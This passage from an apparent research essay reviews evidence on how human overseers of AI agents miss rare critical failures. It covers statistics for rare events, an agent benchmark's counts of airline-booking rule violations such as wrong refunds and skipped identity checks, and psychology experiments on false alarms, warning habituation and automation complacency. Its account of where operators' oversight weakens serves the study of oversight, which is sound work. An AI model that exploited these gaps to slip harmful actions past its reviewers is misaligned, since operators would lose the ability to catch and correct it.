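When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 outputs contain no critical failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a company that produces 10,000 outputs a day would have about 30 critical failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 outputs are too few to establish that.

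Even this limit assumes that operators would notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n, or 60 failures a day in the same company. This is a problem for human oversight because an operator who has stopped paying attention also reports no failures.

Hallowell and colleagues show that a year without recordable injuries can be weak evidence about an ordinary firm's injury rate. If 50 full-time employees work for a year without one, the 95 per cent interval for the firm's rate runs from 0 to 7.68 per 200,000 hours. (The upper end is somewhat higher than the rule of three would give because the interval is two-sided.) The firm's underlying rate could therefore still be more than twice the 2016 national average.

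For the most dangerous failures the numbers become impractical. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test that demonstrated this would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the general argument in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They also put it in Bayesian terms. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without failing. The observer should give a probability of

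t / (t + s)

that it will run for another s hours without failing. When s equals t, the probability is one half. A month without a failure thus justifies only even odds on the next month, and an observer who wants 99 per cent confidence in the next month needs 99 clean months first.

Any stronger claim must rely on something other than the test record. Littlewood and Strigini considered the usual candidates, including good development practice, backup versions written by separate teams, and mathematical proof. They argued that none could make up such a large difference. For example, separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and a proof can't show that the specification is correct.

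Wide use eventually supplies the missing evidence. Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, calculated that someone who took a random American domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years, or seven million flights, before dying in a crash. Researchers can estimate a risk that small only because airlines have flown so many flights. An AI agent with millions of users can build up a record even faster. But the users bear the risk while the evidence comes in, and developers replace their models every few months. The old version's record applies to the new one only if the new one is at least as safe, which is what the record was supposed to establish.

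### What multiplying severity and frequency hides

When waiting for rare failures to happen isn't an option, engineers try to list them in advance. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team writes down each way a system could fail and rates it from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Traditionally, the team then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. The ratings below are invented examples for a coding agent.

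| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear variable name | 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Deletion of a live database | 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |

A team that followed these numbers would work on variable names first. The ratings are only ranks, so a severity of 10 doesn't mean five times the harm of a severity of 2. Losing the database might be many thousands of times worse than a variable-naming fault, but multiplying the ranks counts it as only five times worse. In their joint 2019 handbook, car makers' associations in the United States and Germany replaced the multiplication with tables that give severity the most weight.

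Multiplying a real probability by a real loss is sounder because it gives the expected loss, but that figure leaves out a difference that matters to most people. The common one-hour fault and the rare 101-hour fault in the earlier example have nearly the same expected loss. A firm can plan for the first as routine lost time, but a single occurrence of the second might cause it to lose a customer or miss a fixed deadline.

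Another weakness of the method is that the team rates each failure separately, as though the number of unclear variable names had no effect on how hard it is to detect a deletion. The detection difficulty rating for deletions should rise with the frequency of unclear names if frequent minor errors make operators less attentive, and fall if they keep operators alert.

### Measuring the severity of AI agents' errors

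Most tests of AI agents report the share of tasks completed, so a formatting mistake and a deleted file each count as one failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the frequency and severity of failures separately for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Its safety results come mainly from τ-bench, a simulation in which an agent handles airline customers' requests and can change bookings or issue refunds. A language model read the records and judged whether the agent had broken rules, such as those requiring it to check a customer's identity or charge the right amount.

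Their compliance score is the share of tasks without a violation. Their harm score looks only at the tasks with one. It gives each of these a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and subtracts the average weight from 1. They also combine the two into a safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity weight).

Rabanser and colleagues keep this safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent would still have a good average. That is a good reason, but the safety score has a milder form of the same problem because it multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity. An agent with low-severity violations in 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with high-severity violations in 1 per cent. The highest severity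 weight is only four times the lowest, so a leak of personal data counts the same as four minor violations.

A hypothetical example shows why the separate scores are useful. Suppose a newer model makes far fewer minor violations than an older one but exactly as many grave ones, with at most one violation per task.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Low-severity violations per 1,000 tasks | 95 | 15 |
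| High-severity violations per 1,000 tasks | 5 | 5 |
| Compliance | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Harm score (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Combined safety score | 0.971 | 0.991 |

The newer model has better compliance and combined scores, but its harm score is worse because a larger share of its remaining violations are grave. Its operators would see about a fifth as many violations but would be just as likely to see a grave one.

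In the actual results, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, high-severity ones were rare, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind. This progress very likely extends at least partly to grave errors, but how far is much less certain. The main test ran each model five times on each of 26 airline tasks, for a total of 130 runs. If a model had no grave violations in those runs, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent by the rule of three, and somewhat higher in practice because repeated runs of one task are not independent.

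Rabanser and colleagues did not test whether small and grave errors come from the same weaknesses, but their categories suggest that some do. An agent that miscalculates a refund may be wrong by five dollars or five thousand, depending on the booking, so its small refund errors are fair evidence that it could make large ones. Failing to check who the customer is looks like a different weakness, and a run of correct refunds would be poor evidence that the agent checks identities reliably. Researchers could test this the way Moore and colleagues studied mines, by examining whether an agent's minor violations of one kind predict grave ones of the same kind and of other kinds, controlling for the number of actions it took.

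Serious errors may also be hard to foresee because agents are inconsistent. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only slightly, and agents that could complete a task often failed when they repeated it under the same conditions. An operator who has seen an agent do a job correctly therefore has less reason than it might seem to trust the next attempt. The agent's confidence is only a partial guide. In recent models, it matches their average success rate more closely than before. But on GAIA, the study's other benchmark, which tests general assistants on research and file handling, it has become no better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones.

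## Experiments with false and needless alarms

Only experiments on people can establish how much operators actually check after a long series of false alarms, although failure statistics help us work out how much they should. Psychologists have tested this with threats of electric shock, unreliable alarms and computer security warnings. The harmless events in these experiments were all false alarms or needless prompts, so the results apply to minor errors only by analogy.

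### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks. In one set-up from his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), three successive warnings preceded the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. When a threatened shock did not come, later warnings lost some of their credibility, which Breznitz called the false alarm effect. He looked for this effect in both people's fear and their protective behaviour, then used time pressure to try to separate the two. The distinction matters for oversight because an operator who no longer feels alarmed by a warning may still act on it.

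Later experimenters used alarms that interrupted other work. The best-known result is in Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, and comes from an experiment with 138 students that Bliss reported in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993). The students worked on other tasks while alarms went off, and 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

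Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75 per cent of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75 per cent is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) and misses a quarter of the true alarms. Matching misses a larger share of true alarms as they get rarer. If one permission prompt in 100 is dangerous, an operator who examines one in 100 at random will let 99 per cent of the dangerous ones through. If missing a dangerous prompt could mean losing a day's work, as in the earlier example, this operator should examine every prompt. Bliss tested no rate below 25 per cent, though, and people may not go on matching when true alarms are as rare as one in 100.

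The naive sampler model is one possible explanation of matching. If a person recalls one past alarm at random and does what would have been right that time, the share of alarms they respond to will equal the share that are true. If they instead recalled nine alarms and followed the majority, they would respond about 95 per cent of the time when 75 per cent of alarms are true.

Bliss also varied how urgent the alarms were, but this changed the students' response rates only modestly. That fits the evidence that people adjust better to how often something happens than to how serious its consequences are. The support is weak, because students who ignored an urgent alarm in this experiment faced no consequence as serious as losing a patient or a database.

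### Compliance and reliance

An alarm can affect people both when it sounds and when it is silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action without an alert. A developer who stops to examine a permission prompt is complying with it. One who leaves the agent alone because it has sent no prompt is relying on it to ask when necessary. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance and missed events only reliance, because a false alarm is not evidence that silence is unsafe.

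Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided, and a second had a spoken alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded without a failure but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

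| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report a failure after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms did more harm than misses by these measures. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students whose alarm was perfect. They also tracked the target worse while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure. False alarms therefore reduced both reliance and compliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so operators may come to see the whole system as error-prone.

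But the students still heeded the alarm. The rates at which they agreed with it imply that the false-alarm group missed about 7 per cent of failures, compared with about 4 per cent in each of the other two groups with alarms. The false-alarm group lost sensitivity mostly because they accepted 35 per cent of false alarms as true. This is quite different from an operator becoming reluctant to object. They seem to have looked at the gauge after each alarm, taken longer to decide, and sometimes misread the gauge.

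Eye movements fit this account. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, pilots flew a simulated drone with an alarm that was right 60 per cent of the time. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms led those pilots to look more at the instruments behind the alarm and less at their other tasks. False alarms can therefore make operators check more when checking takes only a glance. Reading a script that an AI agent submits for approval takes much longer, so an operator might approve it without reading it.

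In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while a display warned them of possible collisions. When the warning system was more prone to false alerts, the pilots responded less readily, but their accuracy and tracking improved. This seems at first to contradict the finding that false alarms do more damage.

The event counts help explain why. The share of alerts that were false rose only from 22 to 28 per cent, while the share of conflicts that the system missed fell from 22 to 9 per cent. A slower response may also have helped, because the paths of two aircraft become easier to judge as they get closer. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, 44 per cent of the alarms in the false-alarm group were false. Whether a more sensitive alarm helps probably depends on how many extra false alarms come with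 each extra true one.

### Repeated security warnings

Alarm experiments usually do not separate distrust of the alarm from habituation to its sound. Research on computer security warnings has studied the effect of repetition more directly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them warnings, and found that the response of visual areas dropped sharply on the second viewing and fell further with more viewings.

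Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the process over five days. Fifteen young adults lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day and rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. An eye tracker counted how often their gaze rested on the image. The average fell from 9.1 times on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the count fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or roughly 0.75 from the first showing to the fourth. Overnight it recovered by 0.37, about half the loss. In the brain scans, recovery was clear on the earlier mornings but not on the last.

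Half of the 40 warnings changed appearance from one showing to the next, for example by turning red or jiggling. Participants habituated to these more slowly, though they recovered no better from that habituation overnight. These results don't establish that habituation does harm, because someone who has read a warning several times may need fewer glances to understand it.

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an app store the experimenters had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and knew that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps with these permissions.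 They saw about five permission lists a day, just over a third of which included a forbidden permission.

At the start, students refused 87 per cent of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, those whose warning always looked the same refused 55 per cent, while those whose warning kept changing refused 76 per cent. Breaks also helped, with the odds that a student would refuse one of these apps about twice as high after a day or more without warnings.

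Some of the decline may have been reasonable. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm, and a few may have concluded that the rule did not matter. Others may have grown bored with the study. But both groups started at the same level and had the same harmless experience over the three weeks, so the 21-point gap between them at the end is good evidence that repeatedly seeing an unchanging warning weakens people's response to it. Students often installed apps that asked for the forbidden permissions, even though they still rated those permissions about 6 out of 7 for concern in a survey at the end.

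### Spread to warnings that look alike

In the app store, the harmless and risky requests were of the same kind. The concern about AI oversight is also that a developer may approve hundreds of routine prompts and then face a dangerous one unlike any they have seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested something close to this in a 2019 conference paper, *The Fog of Warnings*. Their study is probably the closest that any laboratory experiment on alarms comes to testing the central claim about desensitisation.

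The experimenters recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a small box showed the participant's score, and the participant had to click "continue". At some point a simulated browser warning appeared instead, apparently set off by the website that the picture came from. Half of the participants saw it after their first picture, before any score boxes, and the others saw it after their fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 boxes. The experimenters randomly assigned people to one of these positions and to either one of four warnings or a picture of a duck. The percentages below are calculated from the reported odds.

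| Warning | Looks like the score box? | Accepted when it came first | Accepted after 14 score boxes | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website asks for the user's location | Very much | 25% | 46% | × 2.60 |
| Website asks to install an add-on | Fairly | 25% | 39% | × 1.95 |
| Browser offers to save a program | No | 3% | 3% | × 1.00 |
| Browser offers to open a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% | × 0.59 (not significant) |

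Seeing 14 harmless boxes in about five minutes nearly doubled the share of people who let a website know their location. The boxes only reported scores, so they gave people no reason to think that a security request was safe. People who saw a warning late were about as worried by it afterwards as those who saw it early, which suggests that they had paid less attention to it but had not come to think it harmless. If people had merely become tired or quick to dismiss things, they would also have responded differently to the duck after 14 boxes, but they did not.

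This experiment nearly passes the three tests for desensitisation. The experimenters counted the serious event separately, the harmless events did not justify less care, and the experimenters randomly assigned who saw them. However, the people who saw the warning late had also sorted 14 more pictures and visited what they took to be 14 more websites without trouble, so they may have become absorbed in the task or come to trust the sites. A further group that sorted 15 pictures without any score boxes would have distinguished these effects from desensitisation.

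The evidence that resemblance matters is weaker than it appears in the table. Only about two people in 60 accepted the offer to save a program at either point, so the experiment could have missed even a large increase in the odds. The offer also made little sense during a picture-sorting task, so it may have put people on guard regardless of how it looked. The result for the add-on request is significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that the change can go only one way.

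More recent work makes the effect more credible. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025), in *The Fog of Warnings*, an article with the same main title, report two field experiments and another brain-imaging experiment in which habituation spread from ordinary notifications to security warnings. Giving the warnings a different look or requiring a different response to them reduced the spread. The researchers argue that the process is unconscious, so it could affect even someone who knows which messages are warnings. If so, reminding developers that some prompts are dangerous may not help much.

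People can also miss new text in a familiar dialog box. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* summarises an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often beforehand cut the share who noticed to a third. An AI agent's permission prompts have much the same form.

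### From false alarms to minor errors

Professional supervisors of AI agents differ from these participants in ways that could push the results in either direction. They have more to lose from a mistake, which should encourage care, but they may also see more prompts in a morning than the students saw in three weeks. Experimenters also set the rate of true alarms far higher than an operator of a good agent would see, at 25 per cent or more in the experiments by Bliss and by Dixon and colleagues. Staff in hospitals and control rooms work with alarm rates that were not set for an experiment. There is still little long-term evidence for AI systems. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial of risk notices inside ChatGPT and Claude, recommends limiting redundant warnings but leaves open whether users will keep attending to the useful ones once the tool is familiar.

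The results are harder to apply to minor errors. Responding to a false alarm turns up nothing, but checking an agent's work may reveal a real fault, and in the small-sample model, finding faults keeps people checking. The warning experiments therefore apply most directly to needless prompts. They give little reason to expect that people become careless when they find and fix errors that are worth the effort.

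An experimenter could test this by adapting the Batman task. Some participants would dismiss 14 score boxes as before, while others would see 14 boxes in the same style, each pointing out a small, real mistake for them to correct. If the second group accepted the location request as often as the first, the harm would come from seeing the box repeatedly, whether or not its contents were worth reading.

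## Experiments on watching for rare failures

Operators can also become less attentive when almost nothing goes wrong. An AI agent that works well for weeks gives its operator few errors to notice, and often no alarm sounds when a serious one occurs. Psychologists began studying this kind of monitoring in the 1940s. Later experiments varied how rare and predictable the failures were, and how similar they were to failures participants had already seen.

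### Long watches

Norman Mackworth designed his clock test for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial one step a second for two hours. It jumped two steps 12 times every half-hour, and they pressed a key whenever they saw this happen. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter in each half-hour after that.

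Mackworth kept the double jumps equally frequent throughout, so this vigilance decrement came from time on the task, not from a change in rarity. Tiredness probably wasn't the only cause, because people stayed close to their early performance when he told them after each jump whether they had caught it. An operator who approves an agent's commands rarely gets such feedback. Mackworth's miss rates can't show whether people became worse at detecting the jumps or needed to be surer before reporting one, a limitation shared by much of the vigilance research that Skinner and Giesbrecht criticise.

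### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked observers to look for a tool among other objects on a noisy background, and varied how often a tool was present. Observers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with X-ray images of luggage. Observers missed 20 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 46 per cent when one image in 50 did.

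Most of this change seems to be in the response criterion, not in sensitivity. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that hits and false alarms both fall as targets get rarer. The criterion can also shift the other way when targets are common. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) quotes a study in which 98 per cent of simulated bags contained a target. Observers gave more false alarms but didn't answer "yes" any faster, which counts against the idea that people miss rare targets only because they get used to giving one answer quickly.

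A worked example shows how far the criterion might move. Suppose observers in the 2005 experiment gave false alarms on 5 per cent of empty images (an invented figure) when targets were common. With 93 per cent hits, that implies a d′ of 3.1. If d′ stayed the same when targets became rare, the fall to 70 per cent hits would come with a fall to about 0.5 per cent false alarms. An observer trying only to minimise mistakes would shift the criterion further and miss about 47 per cent of the rare targets. By that standard, missing 30 per cent is not careless, although the standard gives the same weight to a missed bomb and a needless second look.

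People may also stop looking sooner. The same review reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses in moving displays to how much evidence observers need before they recognise an object as a target. The effect there was small: observers found 48.4 per cent of moderately common targets and 43.5 per cent of rare ones. A tool that makes an operator read a whole script would therefore help someone who stops early, but not someone who reads every line and sees nothing suspicious enough to question.

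Professionals also miss more threats when threats are rare. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested people who had just finished their training. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags, and guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth, which had many. They detected threats better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Since the set with many threats always came fourth, practice may explain part of the improvement. Even so, desensitisation predicts the opposite, that screeners would do worse after a set with many threats.

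All of those threats were dangerous, but an operator of an AI agent has to look for common minor errors and rare critical ones at the same time. Experiments with two kinds of target are therefore a closer comparison. The University of Southampton's *Visual search and the prevalence effect* describes the problem for screeners who look for both bottles, which are common, and explosives, which are rare. When one target is more common, people regularly find it at the expense of the other.

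Adding common targets doesn't seem to be a remedy either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods that Wolfe's group tried for improving the detection of rare targets. Mixing in common targets of another kind did not work. The only method that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were frequent and observers learned whether they were right, but this also raised the number of false alarms.

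This counts against the view that minor errors keep operators alert. It also differs from desensitisation, because the common fault takes up attention that operators need to notice the rare one, and would do so even if every fault were equally serious.

Making the rare target more valuable helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards than when the rewards were equal. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect on the search, as it usually does on the response criterion.

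People are probably worst at finding the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches and found that people are especially prone to miss exceedingly rare items. They mention one sign of possible breast cancer that appears in fewer than one mammogram in 2,000. Ordinary laboratory experiments can't reproduce such rates, because most participants would never see a target. Critical failures of a good AI agent may be rarer than that.

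The low-prevalence effect also appears when people watch something that changes, as supervisors of automated systems usually do. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports a simulation of video surveillance in which people missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two occurred in two hours. Repeated exposure to threats reduced the error rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare, and calls the effect particularly stubborn.

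### Constant and variable reliability

People in visual search experiments do all the searching themselves, whereas people who supervise automation have help that is usually right and must catch what it misses. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunctions the routine failed to detect.

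For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than those whose automation varied. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as evidence of complacency.

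Some participants in the constant-reliability group had consistently poor automation. They had plenty of failures to notice, so the number of failures can't fully explain who stayed attentive. Unpredictability seems to have mattered too. It may be sensible to check an unpredictable system more, because its recent reliability is a poor guide to its future reliability, whereas an operator who knows that a system's reliability never changes only has to learn it once. The experiment had no benchmark for how much checking was worthwhile, so it can't show how much of the difference in attention was complacency in the strict sense.

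When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This suggests that participants who also had to steer and manage fuel shifted their attention to those tasks when the automation seemed to need less of it. If a predictable record by itself made people worse at detecting failures, it should have done so when they were only monitoring too. A developer who answers email while an agent works is in much the same position as the participants with manual tasks.

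Three years later, Molloy and Parasuraman studied automation that failed only once, which is closer to how operators encounter critical failures. Participants with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure when it came late in a half-hour session than when it came early. Time on the task may therefore reduce monitoring even when people have had no earlier failures to get used to. This is one possible explanation for the late-session decline in Anthropic's test of Claude Code.

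In these experiments, people often monitored better when failures were more frequent or less predictable. This contradicts the simplest account of desensitisation, that the more failures people see, the less they respond to the next one. But the participants mostly looked for failures of a kind they had already seen, so the results don't settle whether the same is true when the frequent failures are of a different kind from the critical ones.

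### Practice with one kind of failure

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether experience with one kind of failure helps people catch another. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. An automated assistant raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the assistant by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each showed a reading for ten seconds. They also had to keep up with two small tasks.

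In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed data from 23 engineering students. During training, the experimenters warned all of them that the diagnostic assistant could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half the students, it also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten training faults. In the test that followed, the assistant handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and then misdiagnosed the final fault.

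| | Experienced missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms were much better at catching the next one. The others caught up after the first missed alarm in the test, so experiencing one real failure seems to have helped them more than the warning had. But earlier experience of missed alarms didn't help students catch wrong diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and about three-quarters of each group accepted the wrong one.

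An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, reversed the training. Participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses later verified diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only heard that the assistant might fail, but they did no more checking than that group when the assistant was silent. People apparently learned which function was unreliable and kept trusting the other.

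This is among the most useful evidence on minor errors because it suggests that operators do not treat every error as information about the whole system. It fits the Bayesian model with separate causes, but the same habit could be dangerous when the causes are shared, as in Grigorev's case.

However, each group had only 11 or 12 people, so the 95 per cent interval for the difference in accepting the wrong diagnosis extends about 36 percentage points either way. The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, although a large one is less likely because the groups did not differ in how thoroughly the students verified diagnoses. The experiment also compared two important functions, so it did not test whether trivial faults in one function affect the response to serious faults in the same function.

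### How long the benefit lasts

A single failure can have a fairly lasting effect. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 88 engineering students a similar life-support simulation. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis from the automated assistant at the start. The assistant then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one.

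| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, with no earlier failure | Accepted it, after one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20 per cent of students who had seen no earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had seen one. The longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. If anything, students with no earlier failure did better after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, the opposite of what complacency would cause. But only 11 students made the mistake, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

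Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure lost trust sharply and took most of the session to regain it. They opened 97.4 per cent of the readings needed to verify the assistant's diagnoses, compared with 92.0 per cent for students without an early failure, and the difference did not shrink as trust returned. This fits the Bayesian model better than the small-sample one, but the early failure may also have started a routine that students kept up. About two hours of work is too short to tell whether the extra checking would have faded over weeks.

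Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, 4 of those 5 could not report them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the flow had been much too low. Measuring checks by clicks can therefore overstate how well people oversee a system. For example, a log showing that a developer opened an agent's list of file changes doesn't prove that the developer took in its contents.

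The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that experts show it as well as novices, and that training and instructions can't prevent people from following wrong advice. This is more pessimistic than these experiments might suggest, but the findings are compatible if practice has to include actual failures and reduces mistakes without eliminating them. Nearly a fifth of the students who had practised with missed alarms still failed to notice the next one. These experiments tested students in short sessions, whereas a 2026 field experiment tested ways of keeping data labellers attentive in real work.

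### Trust and monitoring after a failure

Trust can recover while checking stays high, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what operators do. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes an air traffic control simulation in which 204 students worked with automation that correctly handled 24 of 30 conflicts between aircraft and missed 6. The students rated their trust, fatigue and workload every three minutes.

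Students resolved more of the missed conflicts after periods when their trust in the automation was above their own average. They resolved fewer when they were more tired or busier than usual. An earlier study by the same group found that increased trust made people slower to respond. The students' results are correlations, and students who were coping well may have trusted the automation more for that reason. Still, the results suggest that high trust isn't sufficient evidence of complacency, and that fatigue and workload need to be measured separately.

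In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tracked trust and monitoring more closely over time. They put 40 drivers with little or no experience of automated driving into a simulator for three drives of about 15 minutes. The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses and could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove itself, but they remained responsible for safety. In the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive.

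Trust fell by about a third after the first swerve, whether it came early or late, and then recovered fully over time. Monitoring rose when the car failed and fell again once it drove normally. By the end of the drive, drivers in the early-failure group monitored about as much as they had at the beginning. The students in Berlin, by contrast, kept up their extra checking. This may be because a driver who looks up can see that the car is staying in its lane, while a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one until someone checks the readings. An agent's destructive command may also look routine, so the Berlin results seem more relevant to AI oversight in this respect.

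The second drive came closer to testing minor errors. The car made four slight swerves towards the lane marking, none of them dangerous in itself. Drivers spent 27 per cent of the time looking at the video, down from 42 per cent in the first drive, and took manual control 3.3 times on average instead of 1.3. The swerves may have kept them alert, but the second drive also had heavy rain and poor visibility, and Ebinger and colleagues had told the drivers that half of their pay depended on how well they drove. The weather or the pay could also have made them more careful, so the separate effect of the swerves is unknown.

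The third drive can't show whether the slight swerves affected how drivers responded to the strong ones, because all 40 drivers had already experienced the slight swerves, leaving no comparison group. The experimenters had also told the drivers that each drive used a different version of the automation, which gave them a good reason to disregard the earlier swerves.

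## Experiments on tolerance of harmless errors

Operators can also notice a fault and let it pass. If 80 per cent of operators notice a fault in a command and 70 per cent of those object, 56 per cent stop the command. Frequent harmless errors could lower the share who object, without making anyone less observant, by making faults seem less important. Experimenters study this by asking people to judge mistakes that are in plain view.

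### Near misses

Most minor errors, such as a misnamed variable, are harmless by nature, but a near miss is harmless only by luck. For example, an agent might delete the wrong folder, which happens to be empty.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. This resembles outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision more favourably when it turns out well. Baron and Hershey demonstrated that bias in 1988 with 20 participants, who each rated decisions with both good and bad outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with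 692 people, split into groups that saw different outcomes, and again found the bias.

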